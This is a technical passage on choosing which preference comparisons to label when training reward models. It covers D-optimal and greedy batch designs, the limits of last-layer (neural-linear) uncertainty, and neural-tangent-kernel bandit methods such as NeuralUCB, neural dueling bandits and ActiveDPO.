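Shen and colleagues mention a random version of the shortcut, which draws each pair with probability proportional to its derivative. This helps in the example. Drawing two different pairs this way gives the best determinant, 0.25, about 66% of the time. It gives c and e 19% of the time, and a and b, whose determinant is zero, 14% of the time. Random draws work better because the copies keep most of their combined leverage, 16/17, even though each has only half of it.

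A similar problem arises when researchers look for the training examples that most affect a model's predictions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that ranking examples by their separate effects can fail even in linear regression. Removing all k copies of an example, each with leverage h, changes a prediction k(1 − h)/(1 − kh) times as much as removing one. For two copies with the leverage of a and b, the factor is 18, whereas adding the separate effects would give 2. In an experiment on images, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) compared ways of choosing 500 to 5,000 training examples. Choosing them by first-order influence, which adds up separate scores, gave a higher test loss than choosing at random. Influence on a loss is a different score from leverage, so this experiment does not measure how much D-opt loses.

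Hu and colleagues find that recomputing the scores after each removal partly solves the problem. In the pool of four, it solves the problem entirely. Removing pair a, one of the two pairs with the lowest leverage, raises the leverage of b to 8/9. The next removal is then c or e, which leaves a batch with a determinant of 0.25.

### Greedy selection

Building up a batch takes fewer steps than cutting down the pool. Greedy selection starts with a small ridge term, or with M_past, and repeatedly adds the pair with the largest p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M now covers only the information collected so far. Kveton and colleagues use this rule in ADPO, but they wait for each label before choosing the next pair. A batch version selects all the pairs before collecting any labels.

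With a ridge of 0.01, the four pairs start with values of 100 for a and b, 25 for c and 50 for e. The procedure selects a first. The value of b then drops to 0.99 and e falls to 25.25, while c stays at 25. The procedure therefore selects e next, which gives the best determinant. Duplicates do no harm here because a pair's value falls only when the batch already contains a similar pair.

Greedy selection is also cheap. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse after adding v = √(p̂(1 − p̂)) z without inverting the matrix again:

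M⁻¹ − M⁻¹vvᵀM⁻¹/(1 + vᵀM⁻¹v).

The same formula updates each candidate's value with one inner product. For 20,000 candidates and 64 features, that is about 1.3 million multiplications per chosen pair, or 640 million for a batch of 500, which takes a modern processor a few seconds at most. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the gradient shortcut at the size of Shen and colleagues' experiments.

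With a ridge term, the gain in log-determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a pair never adds more to a large batch than to a smaller batch inside it. This guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The bound is loose because the gain is measured on a log scale. In the pool of four, a batch with 63% of the best gain would have an efficiency of only 23%, far worse than the batch greedy selection finds.

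Greedy selection can still produce a poor batch because it never reconsiders a choice. For example, the pool might contain the pairs (1.1, 1.1), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), again with even odds and a budget of two. The procedure takes (1.1, 1.1) first because it is slightly longer than the others, and the final batch is 73% as efficient as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) together.

BAIT, the method in *Gone Fishing* (Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021), deals with this by greedily choosing 2B examples for a batch of B, then removing the least important, one at a time, until B remain. On the pool of three, that would remove (1.1, 1.1) and leave the best batch. Ash and colleagues report that the removal stage sometimes improves results. BAIT applied last-layer Fisher information to image classifiers before Shen and colleagues applied it to reward models.

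BAIT also uses a different criterion, tr(M_C⁻¹M_pool), which it minimises. This sums the prediction variance over the whole pool, weighting each example by p̂(1 − p̂) in the two-class case. Predicting a kind of pair well therefore counts for more if that kind is common in the pool, whereas the determinant does not depend on how common it is. BAIT's criterion suits a pool that resembles the responses the reward model will later score, and the determinant is safer if the pool contains many accidental repeats. On the first pool, both criteria rank a and c above c and e. BAIT's criterion is 4.25 for a and c and 18 for c and e, where lower is better.

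### Rival scores

Shen and colleagues compared their two rules with random choice and five other scores, which use different outputs of the model.

| Score | What it uses from the model | Treatment of similar pairs in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | p̂ | Ignores similarity |
| Maximum difference | Predicted gap zᵀβ̂ | Ignores similarity |
| Unweighted determinant | z | Discounts repeated directions |
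| Coreset | z, grouped into clusters | Gives redundant points less weight |
| BatchBALD | Predictions from many sampled models | Discounts overlapping information |
| D-opt | z and p̂ | Discounts repeated directions |
| Past-aware D-opt | z and p̂, including those of labelled pairs | Also discounts directions already labelled |

Entropy sampling takes the pairs with p̂ closest to 0.5, and maximum difference takes those with p̂ closest to 0 or 1. Both depend only on the size of the predicted gap, so they rank the pool in opposite orders. Neither distinguishes a long z from a short one when the predicted gap is the same. Entropy sampling also gives a top score to two nearly identical responses, although comparing them gives almost no information.

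Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) designed maximum difference for DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They argue that a pair on which the model is confident and wrong produces a large training update. The update is proportional to the probability the model gave the losing response, so at p̂ = 0.95 an upset has a weight of 0.95 and the expected result has a weight of 0.05. If the model's probabilities are correct, upsets happen 5% of the time and the average weight is 0.095, compared with 0.5 for an even pair. The argument therefore works only when the model is overconfident, and Muldrew and colleagues make it mainly for early training, when the model is often wrong. They also use an entropy score, which measures how varied the language model's responses to a prompt are, whereas the entropy in Shen and colleagues' comparison measures uncertainty about which response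 wins.

The unweighted determinant, det Σ zzᵀ, drops the factor p̂(1 − p̂). It would be the D-optimal score if annotators gave numerical ratings of the gap with constant noise. Shen and colleagues trace it to *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), which covers ratings and rankings of several answers. A bad estimate of β cannot distort this score, which could matter in the first round, but maximizing it uses labels on long differences with obvious winners. In a simulation on image features by Kveton and colleagues, the unweighted rule needed more than twice as many labels as ADPO+ to reach the same maximum error, though ADPO+ had the benefit of weights estimated from every label in the dataset.

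A coreset is a small weighted sample on which training gives nearly the same result as on the full data. The version that Shen and colleagues adopted, from *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2016), groups the data into clusters and samples isolated points more often. It was originally designed to speed up computation on labeled data, and it multiplies each feature vector by its label, +1 or −1, before clustering. Candidate pairs have no labels yet, so the method needs some adjustment before it can choose them.

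*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) needs a distribution over models instead of a single fitted one, and approximates it by randomly switching off parts of the network. It scores a batch by the mutual information between the batch's labels and the model's parameters, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters once the labels arrive. Suppose half of the sampled models give a pair a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%. A label would then provide 0.53 bits about which half is right. If every sampled model gives 50%, the label provides no information about which models are right, because their predictions are the same. Entropy sampling gives both pairs the same score because the average prediction is 50% in each case.

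An earlier method, BALD, scored each example separately and added up the scores. Kirsch and colleagues tested it on a set of handwritten digits with three slightly noisy copies of each image. BALD chose copies of the same informative images and did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD, which scores the batch jointly, kept performing well. If the distribution over β is normal, minimising its entropy gives the D-optimal rule. The main practical difference is that BatchBALD can include uncertainty about the body, if the sampled models represent it well.

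Shen and colleagues illustrate these differences with a reward function of two variables that has two peaks. In each of four rounds, every method chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points. Entropy sampling mostly paired points of similar reward, and maximum difference paired extreme points with many others. D-opt chose varied pairs. It often compared many points with a single anchor, probably because a point with unusual features has a long z with almost every partner. The example suits D-opt because the reward changes very steeply. The point (1, 1) scores about 15 higher than the origin, so the outcome of comparing them is practically certain. A rule that does not account for p̂ will waste many labels on such a function, probably more than on real responses of similar quality.

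### Comparisons across prompts

So far, both responses in a pair have answered the same prompt. In a cross-prompt comparison, the annotator sees two prompts with one response each and decides which response is better for its own prompt. The feature difference becomes z = φ(x₁, y₁) − φ(x₂, y₂), and the rest of the method stays the same. Sun and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry regression does not require the prompts to match.

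Allowing comparisons across prompts enlarges the set of z in two ways. It adds pairs, since two responses to each of 50 prompts form 50 pairs within prompts but 4,950 pairs overall. It also adds directions, because the part of φ that encodes only the prompt no longer cancels. The 50 pairs within prompts span at most 50 directions, while the full set can span 99. Enlarging the set cannot lower the best attainable determinant, since every batch of within-prompt pairs is still available.

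Sun and colleagues also argue that annotators should find comparisons across prompts easier, because rewards for different prompts usually differ more than rewards for two responses to the same prompt. They prove this for rewards with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around each prompt's mean. If the rewards within each prompt are normal with variance 1 and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the better of two responses to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. For responses to different prompts, this rises to 72.5% if the prompts' mean rewards are also normal with variance 1, and to 77.8% if the means have variance 3.

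However, easier comparisons can be less informative, because p(1 − p) falls as the gap grows. A cross-prompt pair is more informative only if its longer z outweighs this drop. A selection rule that uses both quantities can search across prompts for pairs with different features but similar rewards, which may be scarce within a single prompt. The same reasoning might explain why every method in Shen and colleagues' experiments gained from cross-prompt comparisons, but entropy sampling gained most. When the pool is more varied, pairs with even odds are less likely to be near-duplicates.

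Some of the extra information may be useless. Ranking responses to one prompt does not require knowing whether that prompt's rewards are high or low overall. In a numerical check in *Poolwise* (2026), subtracting one offset per prompt never changed the order of responses within a prompt, across 378 prompts and eighteen ways of choosing the offsets. The offset matters only when comparing scores across prompts. Yet a determinant criterion gives equal weight to information about every direction, and topic differences can be large. In the earlier example, two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differed by a vector of length 2. At a similarity of 0.5 the length would be 10, and at equal odds the pair would contribute 25 times as much information along the direction of that difference, even if the direction encodes mostly the topic. Cross-prompt labels help to rank responses within prompts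 only to the extent that the same features and weights serve both purposes.

It is also uncertain whether people can compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a mediocre proof. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a single reward scale for all prompts, and that learning across prompts may fail if the reward changes abruptly from one prompt to the next. They used existing reward models as annotators, which can always choose between two responses because they assign a score to each. If those models had learned only from pairs within prompts, as is common, no human label determined how their scores for one prompt should compare with their scores for another, so their cross-prompt choices would partly reflect accidents of training. Human annotators might disagree with those choices, or with each other, far more often than on pairs within a prompt.

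## What is lost by treating only the last layer as uncertain

The selection rules above treat the feature difference z as known, but in a trained network z is an estimate, because the body that produces it was trained on the same comparisons as the head. The neural-linear approximation ignores this by fixing the body at its fitted weights and treating only β as uncertain. The approximation was originally adopted for speed, before it was used in reward modelling.

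### Origins in Bayesian optimisation and bandits

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a slow process, such as training a large network. It fits a fast statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses that model's uncertainty to pick the next one. The usual model was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, replaced it with a network of three hidden layers, each with about 50 units. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way, then swapped its output layer for a Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer, so computation time grew only linearly with the number of observations.

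Snoek and colleagues treat only the last layer as uncertain, which they call a pragmatic choice. It did not always give sensible error bars. With rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output has no upper limit, the estimated uncertainty could become so large that the search explored too much, so they switched to tanh units, whose output is bounded.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, applied the idea to contextual bandits, problems in which a program sees a situation, chooses an action and learns the reward of that action only. Their NeuralLinear algorithm draws a plausible weight vector from the last-layer posterior and takes the action that vector rates highest. Among about fifty algorithm variants, the three versions of NeuralLinear had mean ranks between 17.4 and 22.4 (lower is better), compared with 28.7 to 30.7 for the same kind of network without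 deliberate exploration. Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs had a better mean rank, 13.9, but did much worse on problems that needed a nonlinear model.

The most relevant test by Riquelme and colleagues is the wheel, an artificial problem in which four of the five actions give a large reward only in a small outer region, where it is about forty times the reward for the safe action. A program that stops exploring early never discovers these large rewards. NeuralLinear was probably the best method on this problem, so last-layer uncertainty can be good enough to find something the network has rarely seen. Riquelme and colleagues nevertheless warn that NeuralLinear's estimates may be wrong because the model is so simple.

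Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, state an assumption that would justify treating only the last layer as uncertain throughout training. The assumption is that, for each representation the network learns along the way, some weight vector predicts the reward to within a small error. They concede that this may be too strong to hold in practice.

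### The missing term in the variance

Let ω be the vector of body weights. The reward gap for a pair is z(ω)ᵀβ, and small changes δβ and δω in the weights change it by approximately

zᵀδβ + gᵀδω,

where g is the gradient of the gap with respect to ω. Near the fitted weights, then, the whole network behaves like a logistic regression with the longer input (z, g). Its information matrix has four blocks,

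J = [A C; Cᵀ D],

with the semicolon separating the two rows, and

A = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ, C = Σ p(1 − p)zgᵀ, D = Σ p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

The head block A is the matrix M. Block D holds the information about the body weights, and C measures how much the effects of the head and body weights overlap in the labelled comparisons. A network usually has many more weights than labels, so J needs a ridge term, which adds λI to both A and D.

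For a new pair with gradients z and g, the formula for the inverse of a block matrix gives the variance of the predicted gap as

zᵀA⁻¹z + (g − CᵀA⁻¹z)ᵀS⁻¹(g − CᵀA⁻¹z), where S = D − CᵀA⁻¹C.

The first term is the last-layer variance. The second term cannot be negative, because S is positive definite whenever J is. The last-layer variance therefore never exceeds the variance of the linearised whole network, provided both use the same p and ridge.

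The vector CᵀA⁻¹z in the second term is the value of g that a weighted linear regression, fitted to the labelled pairs, would predict from z. The approximation loses nothing for a new pair whose body gradient matches this prediction, and it loses most for a pair whose body gradient is far from it.

Suppose there is one head weight and one body weight, and annotators have judged sixteen pairs with even odds. All sixteen pairs have z = 1, but eight have g = 1 and eight have g = 0. Then A = 16 × 0.25 = 4, while C and D are both 8 × 0.25 = 2. For a new pair with gradient (1, 1), the last-layer variance is 1/4 = 0.25. In the full formula, S = 2 − 2²/4 = 1 and g − CᵀA⁻¹z = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the second term adds 0.25 and the total is 0.5. The last-layer variance is too low because its formula counts all sixteen labels as measurements of the new pair's reward gap, when only the eight from pairs with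 g = 1 measure it.

The last-layer variance is too small by a factor that varies between pairs, so using it can change which pairs a design selects. A constant factor would leave their ranking unchanged. With the same sixteen labels, a pair with gradient (2, 1) has variance 1 by either calculation, while a pair with gradient (1, −1) has a last-layer variance of 0.25 and a full variance of 2.5. At equal odds, a last-layer rule would select the first pair for annotation and a whole-network rule would select the second. Batch selection has the same problem, since det J = det A × det S and D-optimal selection on the last layer maximises only det A.

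This inequality compares two models, both of which are approximations. Retraining can move the weights too far for a linear approximation to be accurate. The larger variance can also be an overestimate, since with billions of weights and a few thousand labels it depends mostly on the ridge penalty. Designs that use the gradient of the whole network include the missing term but have to deal with this problem.

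### Predictions rather than weights

The design is meant to estimate β, but the uncertainty assigned to β is a poor basis for comparing the two approaches, because β has no single correct value once the body can change. In a ReLU network, doubling every weight and bias that feeds a hidden unit and halving the unit's weight in the head leaves all scores unchanged, so no preference comparison can distinguish the rescaled network from the original.

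In the smallest example, the body has a single weight ω and the embedding is φ = ωu for a measured attribute u, so the score is βωu. Comparisons can determine only the product βω. If the fitted values are β = ω = 1, a pair that differs by u has gradient (u, u), and A, C and D are all equal. The information about β that remains after allowing for the unknown ω is A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ = 0, so the variance of β is infinite. Yet the predicted gap for a pair that differs by 1 in u has variance 1/A, the same as in the last-layer formula. The neural-linear approximation is therefore completely wrong about the uncertainty in β, but its predictions and error bars for reward gaps are all correct.

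### Similar features and false certainty

The approximation is most dangerous when the layers before the last map two different responses to nearly the same vector. The model then predicts a tie with almost no uncertainty, even if no annotator has compared the responses.

Suppose the body computes one feature from two attributes, φ = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂, where u₁ measures accuracy and u₂ measures tone. The labelled pairs so far have differed only in accuracy, and training with a small penalty on the weights has produced ω = (1, 0) and β = 1. Two new responses are equally accurate but differ by 1 in tone. Their feature difference z is 0, so the last-layer variance of the reward gap is also 0. The gradient of the gap with respect to the body weights is (0, 1), and the labels carry no information about ω₂. If the prior variance of ω₂ is 1, the linearised network gives the gap a standard error of 1.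 Gaps within one standard error of 0 correspond to preference probabilities between 27% and 73%. A D-optimal rule on the last layer assigns this comparison a value of zero, even though annotators might care strongly about tone.

The mistake also tends to persist across rounds. The rule does not select comparisons about tone, so the new data give retraining nothing to move ω₂ away from zero, and z is zero again in the next round. Without the weight penalty, ω₂ would stay roughly at its random starting value and z would not vanish, so chance differences between features would offer some protection. Mixing a few randomly chosen pairs into each batch offers more protection.

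Gradients of the body do not detect every such case. No gradient passes through a ReLU that is off for both responses, and the gradients also miss any difference that a frozen embedding leaves out.

Machine-learning researchers call this feature collapse. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) connects it to an experiment with deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process. With a linear kernel this is the neural-linear model, but the experiment used a more flexible kernel. It fitted 200 points on a curve using a network with two output features. The fitted model treated the function values at almost all inputs as nearly perfectly correlated, so a measurement at one point seemed to determine the values at the others. The fit was jagged, erratic outside the data, and more overfitted than that of an ordinary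 network of the same depth.

### Tests of last-layer uncertainty

Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, tested the neural-linear model on small standard datasets, including versions with a gap cut out of the training data, where a good model should be less certain. On the ordinary versions of two datasets, energy and naval, neural-linear models came close to the best published results for neural networks. On the gap versions, models that learned their features by ordinary training failed catastrophically. Ober and Rasmussen explain that such training gives the network no reason to learn features useful for expressing uncertainty far from the data. Other variants, which also treated the noise level as unknown, avoided the worst failures, but often needed extensive tuning to get good results.

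These were regression problems with networks of 50 units per layer. For reward models the broadest evidence is *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark from ETH Zurich that compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- a Bayesian linear head on frozen embeddings
- an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen embeddings
- an ensemble of eight fine-tuned models, each with its own low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights)
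- a model fine-tuned with DPO that switches off random parts of its last layer to get varied predictions

The training sets had between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test was RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs with known preferences. In the two cases examined most closely, which both used the smallest training set, the probabilities predicted by all four methods were off by less than 0.1 on average. Observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01. The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings on a combined score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

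This is encouraging, but the benchmark does not test the quantity that a design uses. It gives each response an interval, r ± k·u, and bounds the gap between two responses by adding their half-widths. A design uses √(zᵀM⁻¹z), in which errors common to both responses cancel. If two responses have identical features and u = 1 each, then with k = 0.5, the benchmark's value for the linear head, the interval for their gap is ±1, while the last-layer standard error of the gap is 0. The benchmark would therefore not detect feature collapse.

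The set-up also partly explains the good bounds. The linear head's matrix omits the factor p(1 − p), so u is not a standard error in the usual sense, and k is 2 for the small networks and the dropout method. The error measure for the bounds does not penalise width, so an interval from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. The experimenters also picked each method's settings partly for good calibration on held-out data. The results show that a suitably rescaled last-layer variance can give usable error bars for pairs like those in RewardBench, but they are weak evidence that the variance ranks unlabelled pairs correctly.

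Errors in this variance matter outside query selection too. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a cautious reward for training language models. If the reward is normally distributed, the cautious reward is its mean minus σ²/(2τ), where σ² is the variance and τ is the same penalty strength as in DPO. With τ = 0.1, a variance of 0.5 lowers the reward by 2.5, but a last-layer estimate of 0.25 lowers it by only 1.25. Hahami and colleagues stress that the correction helps only if σ² tracks the model's actual epistemic uncertainty.

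They also blame yes-or-no labels for poor calibration, because preferences of 51% and 99% can end up as the same label. The complaint is fair for datasets that round a known probability up to 1. It is weaker when each label is a separate human judgement, because 49% of judgements on the 51% pair would then go the other way, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood would include them.

### The empirical-Bayes defence

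Shen and colleagues defend the last-layer approach as a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data. A normal prior on β with variance σ² implies a prior on reward gaps. The gap for a pair has variance σ²zᵀz, and the gaps for pairs i and j have covariance σ²zᵢᵀzⱼ. The body determines every z, so its weights act as parameters of this prior. On this reading, training the body fits the prior to the data, and D-optimal selection then reduces the remaining uncertainty. Shen and colleagues suggest this may explain why their method was more stable than BatchBALD, which also needs a prior for the body.

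The reading is coherent, but it still omits the uncertainty about ω, which is the second term of the block formula. Empirical Bayes normally computes uncertainty as if the estimated prior were the true one.

Shen and colleagues' training procedure also differs slightly from standard empirical Bayes, which chooses ω to maximise the marginal likelihood, averaging over all values of β. They instead fit ω and β together by ordinary maximum likelihood, so the labels are used twice, first to shape the features and then as if they were new evidence about β. Snoek and colleagues took the same shortcut because maximising the marginal likelihood requires a matrix inversion at every training step, and they found that the two methods gave similar results. In Ober and Rasmussen's tests, maximising the marginal likelihood did not reliably improve results. One version did worse than all the others on the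 gap datasets, and another did best by far.

Empirical Bayes is safest when the prior has only a few parameters. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and three hidden layers of 64 units, the body has about 270,000 weights, or 27 per label after 10,000 comparisons. Ober and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood stops protecting against overfitting in such cases. It combines a data-fit term and a complexity penalty. If the overall scale of the function is adjustable, the fit term has the same value at every optimum, so only the penalty distinguishes one set of features from another. The penalty falls as the data points become more correlated.

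Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who invented deep kernel learning, dispute this in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that the best scale depends on how well the features fit the data, so the supposed penalty still contains a fit term. They add that if the argument were right, ordinary Gaussian processes would fit almost straight lines to everything. Their algebra undermines the claim that only the penalty matters, but it does not account for the near-perfect correlations in the experiment. Wilson and colleagues also accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit because it does not represent uncertainty about the network's weights.

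Ober and colleagues also found that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network corrected the failures, which counts against the idea that holding the body fixed is inherently more robust than treating it as uncertain. BatchBALD did poorly against D-opt, but this is not conclusive evidence for holding the body fixed, because randomly switching off units is a crude way to represent uncertainty about the body.

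The bandit experiments provide a better argument for the approximation. Riquelme and colleagues fitted a linear model by variational inference, which trains an approximate posterior step by step. The number of training steps affected performance far more than the difference between the approximate posterior and the exact one did. Exact inference over the last layer alone can therefore outperform unfinished approximate inference over all the weights, especially when the model has to choose its next data before training has converged.

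### Are embeddings already linear in reward?

The other defence is Shen and colleagues' conjecture that reward is already close to a linear function of large language model embeddings, which their experiments do not test. If the conjecture is right, developers could freeze every layer below the head with little loss of accuracy. The weights in those layers would then be fixed, so the last-layer variance would not leave out any uncertainty about them.

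RewardUQ comes close to directly testing whether general embeddings are already nearly linear in reward. It applied the Bayesian linear head to embeddings from general Qwen3 models and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models further trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. On the general embeddings, the linear head did worse than both methods that fine-tune the backbone, which suggests that those embeddings are not nearly linear in reward. On the reward-trained embeddings, its accuracy improved markedly, and so did the share of its predictions that were both confident and correct.

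The ensemble of small networks also performed worse than the fine-tuning methods on general embeddings. With at least 62,000 labels, those networks should have been able to learn a reward that was merely a curved function of the embedding. This suggests that general embeddings leave out some of what determines preferences, or make it hard to extract. *RewardUQ* thus supports the conjecture for embeddings from a trained reward model but counts against it for embeddings from an ordinary language model, the kind Shen and colleagues used.

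A team with few labels can still benefit from freezing a public reward model and training only a new head, provided the new annotators care about the same things as the earlier ones. If they are specialists judging, say, whether a medical answer states its uncertainty properly, the earlier training may have discarded the information needed to predict their judgments, and the last-layer variance will not show that it is missing.

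## Designs built on gradients of the whole network

One way to restore the uncertainty about the body is to build the design from the gradient of the reward with respect to all trained weights. Write θ = (β, ω) for the head and body weights together. Because the score is φ(x, y)ᵀβ, its derivative with respect to β is φ itself, so

∇r(x, y) = (φ(x, y), ∂r/∂ω).

The last-layer vector is therefore the part of the full gradient taken with respect to the head's weights. Subtracting one response's gradient from the other's gives G = (z, g), the longer input from the previous section. The selection rules work as before, with G in place of z and J in place of M.

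This changes the result for the earlier comparison about tone, where z = 0 and the body gradient was (0, 1). With a ridge of 1 and even odds, p(1 − p)GᵀJ⁻¹G is 0.25, while the last-layer value is 0. But J describes the network correctly only if G stays roughly constant while the weights change. The theory of very wide networks gives conditions under which G does so.

### The neural tangent kernel

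Suppose the model gives probability p to the first response in a pair being preferred, and an annotator does prefer it. One gradient step of size η on the Bradley–Terry loss moves the weights by η(1 − p)G, where G is the pair's gradient difference. To first order, this step changes the predicted gap for another pair with gradient difference G′ by η(1 − p)G′ᵀG. The inner product G′ᵀG thus measures how strongly a label on one pair affects the prediction for the other.

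For single inputs, the function ∇r(x)ᵀ∇r(x′) is called the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved two facts about it for fully connected networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide. At random starting weights θ₀, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. It then stays constant during training, so the network behaves like a linear model in fixed features:

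r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

A network with one input u, m hidden units and no activation function shows why width has this effect. Its score is (1/√m) Σ aⱼwⱼu, with all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. A gradient step that raises the score at u = 1 by 1 moves each weight by about 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 for 100 units and 0.005 for 10,000. The gradient changes by about 5% of its length in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

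The head weights aⱼ and the body weights wⱼ each produce half of this rise in the score. The last-layer features wⱼu/√m have also changed by only 5% in the smaller network, but freezing them would have halved the effect of the step. Jacot and colleagues note that individual activations hardly change in their limit, yet their combined change lets the lower layers learn. The last-layer variance can therefore be wrong even when the features are nearly constant.

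The proof assumes normally distributed starting weights, a factor of 1/√width in each layer, a smooth activation function and a fixed training time during which the total error signal stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues suspect that the smoothness assumption is unnecessary. A reward model with a pretrained backbone does not start from random weights, and its width is finite.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, used the kernel to prove a guarantee for exploration with a neural network. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, gives each available action the score

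f(x; θ) + γ√(∇fᵀZ⁻¹∇f/m), where Z = λI + Σ ∇f∇fᵀ/m,

and takes the action with the highest score. Here f is the predicted reward, m is the network's width and the sum runs over past actions. The second term is large for actions whose gradients differ from those of past actions. At the time, methods that explored with the last layer alone had no comparable guarantee.

NeuralUCB assumes only that the reward is bounded, and does not require realizability. If the kernel matrix H over all the inputs that will arise has no zero eigenvalue, a sufficiently wide network can match any rewards on those inputs with a linear function of its initial gradients. To match the vector of true rewards h, the weights must move a distance proportional to √(hᵀH⁻¹h), which appears in the regret bound. This square root is large when h has large components along eigenvectors of H with small eigenvalues.

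After T rounds, the regret (the reward lost by not always taking the best action) is at most Õ(d̃√T). With K actions per round,

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ).

This effective dimension differs from the ratio of traces that Zhang and colleagues reported for their comparisons. It grows slowly with T if the eigenvalues of H shrink quickly. Otherwise the bound may be worthless. In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023), Deb, Zuo and colleagues constructed inputs and rewards for which the bound grows at least in proportion to T, which is no better than the limit that bounded rewards already impose. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), this is the usual case when inputs have more than one dimension, without further restrictions on them.

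The required width is also much larger than the widths used in practice. It grows as T⁷ and as the 21st power of the depth, while Zhou and colleagues used 20 or 100 hidden units in their experiments. They think their width condition is probably loose.

### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, extended the method to comparisons. They train the network with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. In each round, the algorithm first picks the response with the highest predicted reward. The second response is the one that maximises predicted reward plus νσ, where σ measures uncertainty about its gap to the first:

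σ² = (λ/s)GᵀV⁻¹G/m, with V = (λ/s)I + Σ GGᵀ/m.

The theory uses the value of every G at the starting weights. The constant s is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all pairs. Using s for every comparison keeps the error bound valid but makes it loose, because most comparisons provide more information than a pair at this minimum.

The main theorem concerns reward gaps, which are also what a query design tries to learn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted and true gaps of every available pair differ by at most νσ + 2ε, where ν depends on d̃, s and δ. The term ε is the error from treating the network as linear:

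ε = C m^(−1/6) √(log m) L³ (t/λ)^(4/3),

for depth L, t labels and an unspecified constant C. Take a width of 4,096, a depth of 2, 1,000 labels and λ = 1. Even if C is 1, ε is about 58,000, although the theorem limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so no true gap exceeds 2. Bringing ε below 1 would take a width of about 10³⁵.

The experimental results therefore have to be judged without support from the theory. Verma and colleagues used two hidden layers of 50 units and recomputed all gradients at the current weights, including those of earlier pairs. On two artificial nonlinear reward functions, their algorithms had lower regret than methods that assume a linear reward. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still makes the same wide-network assumptions.

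The regret bound also contains a factor of 1/s, which is about 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 but exceeds 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a bound for general classes of reward functions in which this factor appears only in a lower-order term. The large factor in the main term therefore seems to come from the proof method rather than any basic weakness of comparisons.

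A bandit algorithm is penalised for every poor response it tries, so it favours good ones, whereas a query design can include poor responses if comparing them is informative. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, moved closer to query design with Neural-ADB, which also chooses the prompt, taking the one whose responses include the most uncertain pair. They report that the worst loss over all prompts shrinks as √(d̃/T). Their argument requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to grow with the number of labels. This seems hard to justify, because in a network wide enough for the theory, weights outnumber labels, so some eigenvalues of V never rise above the ridge.

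### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, applied these ideas to a language model trained by DPO, which derives the reward from the policy. The reference policy π₀ has no trainable weights, so it drops out of the gradient of the reward gap:

G = τ[∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x)].

Unlike ADPO, ActiveDPO does not require a log-linear policy. It selects the pair with the largest √(GᵀV⁻¹G), where V is the sum of GGᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. The theory adds a ridge term to V. This rule greedily maximizes the unweighted determinant, with gradients in place of z, so it does not account for how predictable each comparison is.

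In the experiments, each round ran as follows:

1. The current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. The algorithm computed a compressed gradient for each response and rescaled it to length 1.
3. It selected 50 pairs one at a time, adding GGᵀ to V after each choice.
4. A reward model trained on human preferences labelled the 50 pairs.
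5. DPO trained the policy on the new labels for four epochs.

The algorithm uses the update to V in the third step to select a batch. This update needs no labels, because V depends only on gradients, and it stops the algorithm from filling a batch with near-duplicates. The policy and its gradients change only once per batch.

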